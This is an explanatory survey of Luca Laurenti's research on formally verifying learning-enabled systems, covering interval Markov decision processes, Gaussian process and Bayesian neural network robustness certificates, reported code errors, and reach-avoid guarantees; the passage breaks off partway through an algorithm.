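# Luca Laurenti's research network and the verification of learning-enabled systems

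## Oxford, 2015 to 2019: the people and the methods they started from

Luca Laurenti is a researcher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands who works on mathematical guarantees for learning-enabled systems, which contain learned, uncertain components. Examples include a drone whose model of its own motion comes from flight data and a car that uses a neural network to steer from camera images. Engineers usually test such a system by running it many times and counting the failures, but it can pass ten thousand runs and then fail on an input that nobody tried.

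In formal verification, an engineer writes down a mathematical model of the system and a property it should satisfy, for instance that the drone never enters a no-fly zone, and an algorithm tries to prove that the model satisfies it. A successful proof covers every behaviour of the model, but it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. When chance plays a part, the result is a probability, for example at least 0.99 that the drone stays out of the zone for the next hundred steps. Most of Laurenti's work concerns computing such probabilities when part of the model comes from data.

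### The people

According to TU Delft's profile page, *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti*, Laurenti is a tenure-track assistant professor at the Delft Center for Systems and Control. He also co-directs the HERALD lab, which develops AI methods for automated vehicles that share the road with people (TU Delft, *HERALD Lab*). Marta Kwiatkowska supervised his doctorate at Oxford from 2014 to 2018, with Luca Cardelli as co-supervisor (University of Oxford, *Marta Kwiatkowska*). He held a research post in her group from 2019 to 2021, before and during his move to Delft.

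Kwiatkowska specialised in probabilistic model checking, the branch of formal verification that computes the probability of events in random systems. She led the development of PRISM, a widely used program for such checking that dates from around 2002. Cardelli, who worked at both Microsoft Research in Cambridge and Oxford, contributed the knowledge of biology. Alessandro Abate, Oxford's Professor of Verification and Control, came from control theory. In 2008 he had published a paper with Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry on how likely a controlled random system is to stay in a safe set, and how likely it is to reach a given set. The network still works on both questions.

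Morteza Lahijanian held a research post with Kwiatkowska from 2015 to 2018, partly funded by a mobile robotics grant, and later moved to the University of Colorado Boulder. He had already worked on synthesis, which computes a controller that meets a specification, whereas verification checks an existing one. Andrea Patane and Matthew Wicker joined as Kwiatkowska's doctoral students in 2017 and 2018. Patane's thesis was on the adversarial robustness of Gaussian processes, and Wicker's was on the adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks. These were the two kinds of learned model that the group took up at the end of the decade.

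### Chemistry first

Laurenti's first paper, *Stochastic Analysis of Chemical Reaction Networks Using Linear Noise Approximation* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and Laurenti, 2015), was about chemical reaction networks, not machine learning. A chemical reaction network is a list of reactions, such as A + B → C, each of which occurs at random at a rate that depends on how many molecules are present. In a living cell, some molecules are present in such low numbers that chance matters a good deal.

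The full description of a network, the chemical master equation, has one equation for every possible combination of molecule counts. With ten species and up to 100 copies of each, that is 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰ combinations. The usual alternative is to simulate the network many times, which is also slow. The three authors used the linear noise approximation, which treats the random fluctuations around the average as Gaussian. For ten species, an algorithm then has to track ten averages and 55 variances and covariances over time. They added a logic for stating properties of the molecule populations and an algorithm for checking them. The results are approximate because the linear noise approximation becomes exact only as the populations grow large.

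A year later, Bortolussi, Cardelli and colleagues (2016) extended the method to a harder problem in *Approximation of Probabilistic Reachability for Chemical Reaction Networks using the Linear Noise Approximation*: estimating how likely a network is to enter a given region within a given time. They considered only regions defined by linear inequalities. This restriction helps because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so whether "A plus twice B exceeds 50" depends on only one number, however many species the network has.

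They worked with Gaussian processes (GPs), which are probability distributions over functions. Here the functions are molecule counts over time. GPs appear again below, as models that a computer learns from data.

Other papers from these years were about finding a reaction network that meets a given specification, or about how cells keep working despite noise. Laurenti's thesis, *Noise and prediction in molecular systems* (2018), is part of this biological work.

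### From infinitely many states to finitely many

Stochastic hybrid systems linked the work on molecules to the work on machines. A heated room is a simple example, since its temperature varies continuously, its heater is either on or off, and open doors and weather add noise. In 2017 Laurenti, Abate and four colleagues published *Reachability Computation for Switching Diffusions*, on systems of this type that evolve in continuous time.

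Temperature is a real number, so the room has infinitely many states, and a model checker cannot enumerate them. The analyst therefore replaces the continuous system with a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many states, built so that guarantees proved for the model also hold for the system. To build it, the analyst divides the temperature range into cells, say one per degree, makes each cell a state, and works out how likely the room is to move from one cell to another.

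But this probability depends on the room's starting temperature within the cell. The chance of being above 21 degrees at the next step might be 0.1 from 20.0 degrees and 0.3 from 20.9 degrees. One option is to pick a single representative number, estimate the error separately and add it to the final answer. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) note in *Beyond Interval MDPs* that this gives conservative guarantees. The other option is to keep the whole interval, [0.1, 0.3], in the model.

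Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, took this option for hybrid systems that move in discrete time steps. All of the Oxford group's senior figures were on the paper: Lahijanian, Abate, Kwiatkowska and Cardelli. Their abstraction was an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a type of model that Givan, Leach and Dean had earlier studied in AI as the "bounded-parameter" Markov decision process. An IMDP has

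- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- for each state $s$, action $a$ and successor $s'$, a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under $a$.

At each step the controller picks an action. An imaginary adversary then picks the actual transition probabilities, and may choose any numbers that respect the intervals and add up to one. To get a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success, the analyst assumes that the adversary always does its worst. If $V_k(s)$ is the guaranteed probability of success from state $s$ with $k$ steps to go, then

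$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \; \min_{\gamma} \; \sum_{s'} \gamma(s')\, V_k(s'),$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over the probability distributions that the intervals for $s$ and $a$ allow.

The inner minimum is an optimisation problem that can be solved by sorting. Suppose an action has three possible successors: the target, with value 1; a state from which the system succeeds half the time, with value 0.5; and a failure, with value 0. Their probability intervals are [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.3]. Every successor must receive at least its lower bound. The lower bounds add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 of the probability to distribute.

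The pessimistic calculation assigns the spare probability to the worst successor first. The third successor receives 0.2, which raises it to its upper bound of 0.3. The remaining 0.1 goes to the next worst, the second, which rises to 0.2, and the first stays at 0.5. The value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.60. The optimistic calculation begins with the best successor. The first receives all 0.3 of the spare probability, which raises it to its upper bound of 0.8, so the value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.85.

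| Successor | Value | Interval | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Result** | | | **0.60** | **0.85** |

An algorithm repeats this update for every state and action at each step, keeping a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each state. The true probability lies between these values for every starting point in the cell, because the real system's transition probabilities always lie within the intervals. If the gap is too wide, the analyst can repeat the calculation with smaller cells. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables, so this soon takes a lot of computation.

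Part of the gap comes from the intervals themselves. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example with six cells in which the real system lands in the fifth or sixth with probability at least 1/5. Because the intervals bound each cell separately, the adversary may assign zero probability to both. The lower bound is still valid, but lower than it needs to be.

### The turn to learned models

All of this assumes that the system's equations are known. By 2018 the group had begun to study models learned from data, starting with the case where the mathematics is simplest.

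A GP can serve as a learned model. Before seeing data, the analyst chooses a kernel $c(x, x')$, a function that fixes how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. Let $C$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $c_x$ the vector of kernel values between a new input $x$ and each training input, and $y$ the observed outputs. If the mean before any data is zero, the prediction at $x$ is Gaussian, with mean and variance

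$$m(x) = c_x^{T} C^{-1} y, \qquad v(x) = c(x,x) - c_x^{T} C^{-1} c_x.$$

The observations shift the mean towards the observed values, in proportion to how closely related they are to $x$, and reduce the variance. The updated distribution is the posterior. For a GP with Gaussian noise or no noise, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

The model supplies a variance at every input, but that does not establish safety over a set of inputs, which is a far stronger requirement than safety at each point. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy calculation. If the outputs at ten inputs are each safe with probability 0.85, independently of the others, the probability that all ten are safe is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. The sets of interest, such as all images within a small distance of a given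 one, contain infinitely many points.

Their paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, bounds the probability that somewhere in a set $T$ around an input $x^*$ the prediction drops by more than $\delta$. The bound has the form

$$P\big(\exists x \in T:\; z(x^*) - z(x) > \delta\big) \;\le\; e^{-\eta^2 / 2\xi}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest variance, over the set $T$, of the difference between the two outputs. The quantity $\eta$ is the margin $\delta$ minus two terms. The first is the largest drop in the mean prediction over $T$. The second is an integral, due to Dudley, that bounds the expected maximum of the random part of the function over $T$. It grows with the size of $T$ and the number of input dimensions. If the two terms add up to $\delta$ or more, the theorem gives no bound.

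If $\eta$ is 0.3, the bound is about 0.011 when $\xi = 0.01$ but 0.32 when $\xi = 0.04$. The suprema in these formulas are hard to compute, so the method encloses the kernel between simpler functions and carries the enclosure through the equations above. It then splits the set into smaller pieces to tighten the result.

On a two-dimensional regression problem with 128 training points, they compared the bound with values from 10,000 functions drawn from the GP, each evaluated at 2,025 grid points. The bound was closer to the sampled values near the origin, where the variance was low, than at a point where the variance was high. They then used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. In the worst case, the computation needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they varied only 14 small patches across three images. For some patches the bound nearly doubled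 when the permitted change per pixel rose from 0.05 to 0.15, and for others it hardly changed.

A second MNIST result concerned a popular defence against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), which rejects any input where the model's variance is high. More training data made the variance around the three test images stand out more. Adding layers to the neural network that the GP represented made it stand out less, which suggests that the defence weakens for deeper networks. Three images are limited evidence, but the finding fitted such defences' already mixed record.

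A fully connected neural network with random weights approaches a GP as its layers grow infinitely wide. Real networks have finite width, so the GP bound is only an approximation for them, with an error that nobody could compute at the time, as the group conceded in its next paper.

### Sampling a Bayesian neural network

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) dealt with finite networks directly. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and training updates this distribution on data to give the posterior. Unlike a Gaussian process, a BNN has no formula for its posterior, so practitioners approximate it. The method uses the fact that a single set of weights drawn from the posterior gives an ordinary neural network, and tools for verifying ordinary networks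 already existed.

Their procedure runs in a loop:

1. Draw weights from the (approximate) posterior.
2. Use an existing verifier to decide whether any input in the set $T$ changes the network's output by more than the permitted amount.
3. Record yes or no, and update the running fraction of robust networks.
4. Stop once there are enough samples for the required precision.

The fraction estimates what later papers call probabilistic robustness, the probability over the posterior that every input in the set gets a safe output. The user chooses two numbers in advance, an error $\theta$ and a probability $\gamma$ that the estimate misses by more than $\theta$. Under the Chernoff bound, $n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$ samples are enough. The paper sets both numbers to 0.075, which gives 292 samples. Each sample requires solving a verification problem, so the paper also uses a sharper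 bound, due to Massart, that needs fewer samples when the robustness probability is near 0 or 1. For example, if the data already show that this probability is at most 0.1, 171 samples are enough.

The experiments compared three ways of approximating the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weights from a random process that converges to the true posterior, variational inference fits a simpler distribution to it, and Monte Carlo dropout switches parts of the network off at random. On images of ones and sevens, the three had similar accuracy but different robustness. As the permitted perturbation grew, the estimated probability changed smoothly with HMC and variational inference but jumped from 1 to 0 with dropout, as if the network had hardly any uncertainty in its weights. On a two-class set of German traffic signs, with a network of about 4.3 million weights, the HMC model was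 the most robust but in some cases less accurate. Choosing a BNN by accuracy alone may therefore lead to the wrong choice for safety-critical use.

The larger experiments, on traffic signs and the full set of digits, used known attack algorithms instead of the verifier in step 2. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so these results measure robustness to particular attacks, which is a weaker property than robustness to every input in the set.

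Even with a real verifier in step 2, the guarantee is statistical, unlike the one in the GP paper. An estimate of 0.95 means that the true probability is at least 0.875, unless the random draw of networks was unlucky, which has up to a 7.5% chance of happening. Someone who checks a thousand images this way should be prepared for as many as 75 wrong estimates, without knowing which they are. Higher precision requires more samples. With $\theta$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.001, the Chernoff formula requires about 3.8 million, though Massart's rule would require far fewer if the probability were close to 0 or 1.

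Unlike the statistical estimate, a certified bound does not depend on random samples. When the GP theorem gives 0.011, the probability under the model is at most 0.011. The bound may be loose, however, and the true value could be a hundred times smaller. It also inherits any fault in the model, as the statistical estimate does, and for a BNN that includes the gap between the approximate posterior and the true one. Still, for a component that has to work on millions of inputs, a bound that cannot fail by chance is worth some looseness. In 2020 the group found an algorithm that computes such a bound for BNNs.

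## 2019 to 2024: proving that Bayesian neural networks are robust

The algorithm comes from Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*. It gives a certified lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which Cardelli and colleagues had estimated by sampling. In symbols, for a set of inputs $T$ and a set of safe outputs $S$, this is

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \text{Prob}_{w}\big(f^{w}(x) \in S \;\text{ for every } x \in T\big),$$

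where the weights $w$ come from the posterior and $f^w$ is the ordinary network with those weights. In image recognition, $T$ might contain every image in which no pixel differs from a given image by more than $\epsilon$, and $S$ the outputs for which the predicted class stays the same.

$H$ is the set of weights for which the network is safe on all of $T$, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the posterior mass of $H$. Nobody can compute $H$ exactly for a network of useful size. Even deciding whether one weight vector belongs to $H$ is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. But the posterior mass of any part of $H$ is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. If an algorithm finds a region inside $H$ that holds 60% of the posterior mass, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.6.

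To find such a region, the algorithm draws a weight vector from the posterior and puts a box around it, with a width for each weight proportional to that weight's posterior spread. It then checks whether every network in the box is safe on every input in $T$. It keeps the box if they all are and discards it if not, then draws again.

Boxes are convenient because the most common way to train a BNN fits a Gaussian posterior in which the weights are independent. The mass of a box is then a product with one factor per weight:

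$$P(\text{box}) = \prod_{j} \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right].$$

Here $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the lower and upper ends of the box along weight $j$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the weight's mean and standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The lower bound is the sum of the probability masses of non-overlapping boxes. Random draws only determine which boxes the algorithm checks, so unlucky draws can make the bound weaker but never false.

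### Checking a box

The check has to cover infinitely many networks and infinitely many inputs at once. Interval bound propagation does this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron receives an input between 0.9 and 1.1 through a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the product lies between 0.36 and 0.66. The smallest and largest products always come from the endpoints of the two ranges, so four multiplications are enough to find them. The algorithm adds up the ranges that arrive at each neuron, applies the activation function to both ends of the result, and moves on to the next layer. If the output range lies inside $S$, every network in the box is safe.

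These ranges are often wider than necessary because the method doesn't track how the neurons depend on the same input. If two neurons both compute $0.5x$ for an input $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, each has the range 0.45 to 0.55, so their difference appears to lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, although it is always zero. Linear bound propagation stores the bounds as linear functions of $x$, so $0.5x - 0.5x$ cancels.

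Verifiers for ordinary networks already used linear bounds, but in those networks only the activation functions are nonlinear. In a BNN, each layer also multiplies an unknown weight $W$ by an unknown activation $z$. Wicker and colleagues dealt with this using an inequality due to McCormick. If $W$ is at least $W^L$ and $z$ is at least $z^L$, then $(W - W^L)(z - z^L)$ can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

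$$Wz \;\ge\; W^L z + W z^L - W^L z^L,$$

which is linear in both unknowns. A similar inequality gives the upper bound. The running time grows in proportion to the number of layers for intervals and to its square for linear bounds.

### The mass of a box in many dimensions

A range of two standard deviations either side of the mean holds 95.45% of one weight's probability mass. For 1,000 independent weights, the box holds 0.9545¹⁰⁰⁰ of the mass, or about 6 parts in 10²¹. At three standard deviations it holds about 7%, and at four about 94%. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that adding boxes doesn't solve the problem, because the method would need exponentially many. The boxes therefore have to be wide, but wider boxes make the propagated bounds looser, so the check fails more often. Extra layers and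 neurons loosen the bounds further.

Given this, the 2020 results looked remarkable. The first application was aircraft collision avoidance, where a BNN with 512 hidden neurons takes the positions and speeds of two aircraft and picks one of nine advisories. One property required "descend" to be the top advisory throughout a region of inputs. Interval propagation gave a lower bound of 0.9739 in 136 seconds, and linear propagation gave 0.9798 in 723 seconds. For the equivalent "climb" property, they gave 0.9701 and 0.9867 respectively. For two properties that ruled out a wrong advisory in a region, both methods gave 0.9999.

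Wicker and colleagues also reported bounds for MNIST networks with more than a million weights. With two layers of 512 neurons, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. However, the permitted changes were very small, at 0.025 per pixel for networks with one hidden layer and 0.001 for networks with two. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so the set $T$ contains no 8-bit image other than the original.

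### An error in the code

The figures are high partly because the MNIST networks had very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of around 10⁻⁵ according to Batten and colleagues. A box can therefore span many standard deviations and still be small enough to check. But a BNN with so little uncertainty in its weights is close to an ordinary network.

The rest of the explanation is a programming error, which Batten and colleagues found while reproducing the results. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities across the weights within each box, then adds up the boxes. The 2020 code first merged the ranges from all the boxes for each weight, then multiplied across the weights. For example, with two weights and two boxes, each box might cover a separate 10% of each weight's probability mass. Each box then holds 1%, so the total should be 2%. The code would return 20% × 20% = 4%,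 because it also counts two combinations of ranges that nobody checked. In this example, the ratio of the code's result to the correct total doubles with each additional weight.

Batten and colleagues showed the code to two machine learning experts without suggesting that anything was wrong, and both found the same mistake. They concluded that the method was correct but that the published values were large overestimates. They re-ran the MNIST networks with corrected code but not the collision-avoidance tests, so the values of 0.97 and above for those tests come from the faulty calculation and shouldn't be relied on.

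They also developed two algorithms that improve the method. The original uses the same box width for every image, which may be too wide for one image and needlessly narrow for another. The first new algorithm starts with a small box, enlarges it in steps until the check fails, and keeps the last box that passed. The second also uses the network's gradient to stretch the box further in directions where the output should stay safe. They proved that neither does worse than the original on the same sampled weights. The table shows the average lower bound on probabilistic robustness when all three methods get the same number of bound-propagation runs.

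| Network (layers × neurons) | Permitted change | Original, corrected | Growing boxes | With gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
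| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The gains are large for one hidden layer and small for the bigger two-layer networks. None of the methods certified anything for the network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, which has about 1.9 million weights, though it was also a poor classifier, with 68% accuracy. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the permitted change was zero, so the 35.6% is only a lower bound on the chance that a sampled network classifies the unaltered photograph correctly. Only the last three layers of that network were Bayesian.

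### Robust decisions

Probabilistic robustness concerns a single network drawn from the posterior. In practice, a BNN usually averages the predictions of all its networks and picks the class with the highest average. This decision can be right everywhere in $T$ even when probabilistic robustness is low. For example, suppose the posterior has three equally likely networks, each of which fails somewhere in $T$, but never at the same input as another. No network is safe on the whole set, so probabilistic robustness is zero. But if each network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 where it succeeds and 0.1 where it fails, the average never drops below (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.63, so the BNN always picks the right class.

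*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) called this second property decision robustness and adapted the box method to it. For each box, which no longer needs to be safe, bound propagation finds the lowest probability that any network in the box assigns to the right class on any input in $T$. The algorithm adds up these minima, weighted by the posterior mass of their boxes, and assumes a probability of zero for networks outside the boxes. If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and the minimum in each is 0.8, the average probability of the right class is at least 0.72. The paper also derived upper bounds on both kinds of robustness, which can show that a BNN is unsafe.

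In their largest test, they divided the inputs of another collision-avoidance system, made up of 40 small BNNs, into 1.8 million regions. They reported a probabilistic robustness above 0.98 for 74% of the regions and below 0.05 for 21%, while 6% remained undecided. The computation took 61 hours. Because the system was 92% accurate, they inferred that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust.

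The 74% is hard to reconcile with the stated settings. The experiment used five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations from its centre. Each network has at least 1,000 weights, and if those weights are independent and Gaussian, one such box holds at most about four millionths of the probability mass. Five boxes therefore can't hold 0.98 of it, and the result doesn't follow from the method unless the boxes were wider than described.

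This problem disappears when the posterior is a finite list of sampled networks, as with HMC. Each sample is a box of zero width with a known probability mass. The algorithm checks the samples one at a time, and the guarantee covers only those samples.

The same paper includes a two-class traffic-sign network that takes images of 2,352 values each. For one photograph of a speed-limit sign, the probability of the right class stayed above 0.81 under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a nonsense sign, neither class's probability could exceed 0.75, which certifies that the network's prediction stays uncertain. Wicker and colleagues obtained useful bounds for a convolutional network of 471,000 weights on this task, but only after training it for robustness.

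That training method changes the likelihood, the term in Bayesian learning that measures how well a set of weights explains the data. The new version scores the worst prediction near each training image instead of the prediction on the image itself. Wicker's Oxford thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), reported certified accuracies of up to 75% on MNIST for changes of 0.1, and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 for changes of 1/255. Using interval bounds during training roughly doubled the largest change he could certify. These changes are much larger than those in the 2020 paper, so the training method for a BNN matters at least as much as the method used to check it.

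### Averaging one layer at a time

The box methods search the space of all the weights at once. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoided this by treating the layers of a network like the time steps of a random system. If $W_k$ holds the random weights of layer $k$, $\phi$ is the activation function and $h$ turns the final output into a prediction, then (leaving out the biases)

$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(W_K z)\big], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_k(\phi(W_{k-1} z))\big].$$

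The calculation runs backwards, like the one for IMDPs, but each step averages over a single layer's weights. The last step gives $V_0(x)$, the BNN's average prediction for the input $x$.

Averaging gives much tighter bounds than assuming the worst. For a fixed $z$, the weighted sum that enters a neuron is Gaussian. If it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exact formula gives an average output of about 0.40 for the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. A method that allows any value within three standard deviations can only bound the output between 0 and 3. In deeper layers the exact functions become too complicated, so BNN-DP encloses them between piecewise linear functions and passes these back. The basic calculation takes polynomial time, but splitting the functions into more pieces to tighten the bounds can take exponential time in the number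 of neurons.

BNN-DP was compared with a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues, which cuts off each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations. A cut-off at three keeps only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two layers of 48 neurons. On data about a robot arm, BNN-DP confined the average prediction of a BNN with two layers of 256 neurons to a range 0.97 wide. The older method's range was 2,716 wide with a cut-off at three, even though it ignored most of the posterior. Depth is still a problem for BNN-DP, whose range widened to 69 with a third layer.

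On MNIST, Adams and colleagues' method, BNN-DP, certified decisions against changes of 0.015 per pixel for one layer of 64 neurons and 0.0032 for three layers, respectively about one and a half times and twice the older method's figures. The older method did better on convolutional networks. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, it certified changes of 0.00122, against 0.00065 for BNN-DP, although it took 319 seconds and BNN-DP took 3.7. Adams and colleagues attribute the older method's lead to its covering a smaller share of the posterior as networks grow. That is plausible, and it means that the two methods' figures describe different guarantees.

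### How large a network

Certifying even ordinary networks takes a lot of computation. In their survey *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) recommend certification for safety-critical and security-critical uses and suggest less computationally demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere. They note that methods that may fail to reach a verdict, such as bound propagation, scale better than those that always do. Certifying BNNs also requires covering the posterior, and Batten and colleagues concede that their algorithms remain extremely sensitive to the number of weights. They expect tighter checks of each box to help.

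The largest networks with non-zero bounds in these experiments were a specially trained traffic-sign network with roughly 470,000 weights and an MNIST network with two layers of 512 neurons and roughly 670,000 weights. The average bound for the MNIST network was 26%, for changes smaller than a grey level. Both networks are tiny by the standards of modern AI, but networks of this size are enough for some controllers with few inputs. The limit on network size varies with the width of the posterior, the depth of the network and the size of the permitted change.

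Later papers include *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) and *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025). One idea from robust BNN training is to reduce a random network to a set of ordinary ones. The second paper applies this idea to variational autoencoders, which compress data into a random code and reconstruct the data from it.

### Do BNNs resist attacks anyway?

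Alongside this work, Ginevra Carbone, Wicker, Laurenti and three colleagues argued at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 that BNNs have a natural resistance to gradient-based attacks. Such an attack calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the neural network's error, and makes that change in one step or in many. They extended the argument in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

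Their argument starts from the fact that real data occupy a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, since most combinations of pixels don't resemble real images. Training data determine how a network behaves along this surface but barely constrain it in directions that lead off the surface, and attacks exploit those directions. Different networks in the posterior have different gradients there. With infinite data, infinitely wide networks and perfect training, these gradients cancel when averaged, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. Even then, the theorem doesn't rule out adversarial examples that an attacker could find in some other way.

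The 2020 experiments suggested that the effect carried over to real networks. BNNs trained with HMC on MNIST kept an accuracy of 97% under a strong multi-step attack. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the code and found three faults in the attack. It applied the softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities, twice. It averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss for their averaged prediction. Large output values also caused numerical overflow, which made many gradients exactly zero. With these faults fixed, accuracy under the same attack fell from 97% to 2.2% for HMC and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference.

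Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, an HMC network was 0.57% accurate on MNIST and an ordinary network of the same design was 1.10% accurate. On Fashion MNIST, the accuracies were 6.7% and 8.0%. Guessing would give 10% on either dataset. They also found no significant difference with smaller changes. They accept the theorem and dispute only the experimental evidence. This is reasonable because a result about infinite networks implies little about finite ones without a bound on the difference between them.

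They also tested whether a BNN would at least be uncertain about altered images, so that it could reject them. Their attack first made the network misclassify an image, then adjusted the image further to lower the network's uncertainty. They scored each model by its accuracy on the images it accepted, averaged over different rejection rates. Rejecting at random would score 50%, and the worst possible score was 12.5%. On MNIST, three of the four kinds of BNN scored between 17% and 28%. The fourth, HMC, scored 60% on MNIST but only 41% on Fashion MNIST.

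None of this affects a correctly computed certificate, which holds against every attack within the permitted change. Certificates also provide some evidence for BNNs without relying on attack code. Wicker found in his thesis that a BNN on MNIST could be certified for significantly larger changes than the same network with ordinary training. The BNN may be more robust, or the bounds may only be tighter for it. Certificates can't settle the matter at the changes of 0.3 that Feng and colleagues used, since even the robustly trained MNIST networks in the thesis were certified only for changes of 0.1.

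## 2020 to 2025: from single predictions to controlled systems

A robot makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, so certifying a single BNN prediction is not enough to show that the robot is safe. From 2020, Laurenti worked increasingly on sequences of decisions. He also moved from a computer science department to a control department. His papers list his affiliation as Oxford in 2021 and the Delft Center for Systems and Control by January 2022.

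In 2023 he won a grant from NWO, the Dutch Research Council, to verify and control random systems with BNNs. In his abstract, published in TU Delft's *NWO ENW-M grant for Luca Laurenti*, he writes that deep learning is fragile and opaque, which could be fatal in a self-driving car. He proposes "a shift towards Bayesian deep learning" to combine neural networks with strong guarantees of correctness. The short abstract doesn't argue the case in full, but the usual argument is that the networks in a BNN's posterior disagree where data are scarce, so a proof can account for what the model hasn't learned.

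The table shows the number of journal and conference papers, excluding preprints, in the online bibliography *Luca Laurenti*, grouped roughly by field. The abbreviations name some of the venues.

| Period | Biology and medicine | Verification and logic | Machine learning and AI | Control and robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 4 (CMSB) | 2 (CAV, QEST) | 0 | 1 (HSCC) |
| 2019–2021 | 2 | 1 | 8 (AAAI, NeurIPS, UAI) | 9 (CDC, HSCC, ICRA) |
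| 2022–2025 | 1 | 1 (FM) | 8 (AAAI, ICML, NeurIPS) | 18 (CDC, HSCC, L4DC) |

The later control papers were partly a return to hybrid systems and verification. Laurenti had published at HSCC and CAV, conferences on those two subjects, in 2017, before any of the work on BNNs.

### Working backwards from the target

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a BNN as a model of how a system moves. If $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the controller's action and $v_k$ Gaussian noise, then

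$$x_{k+1} = f^{w}(x_k, u_k) + v_k .$$

They wanted a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, for instance the chance that a robot gets to its goal within 50 steps without hitting an obstacle. Running the BNN forwards is awkward, because after one step the state is a complicated distribution and no longer a point. They worked backwards instead, as in the IMDP calculation. Let $G$ be the target and $S$ the safe states outside it. With $N$ steps in all,

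$$V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\, p(x' \mid x, u_k)\, dx',$$

where $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $G$ and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the BNN's distribution over the next state. $V_0(x)$ is the reach-avoid probability from $x$. Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a BNN, so the algorithm divides the states into cells and computes a lower bound for each:

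1. Give every cell in the target the value 1 and every other cell the value 0.
2. For each safe cell, set a threshold equal to the highest value among the nearby cells at the next step.
3. Draw a box of weights, as in the 2020 method, and use bound propagation to enclose every state that the system could reach from the cell, for all weights in the box and all noise up to a fixed limit.
4. Keep the box if all of those states have at least the threshold value.
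5. Multiply the threshold by the posterior mass of the kept boxes and by the probability that the noise stays within its limit. The product is the cell's new value.

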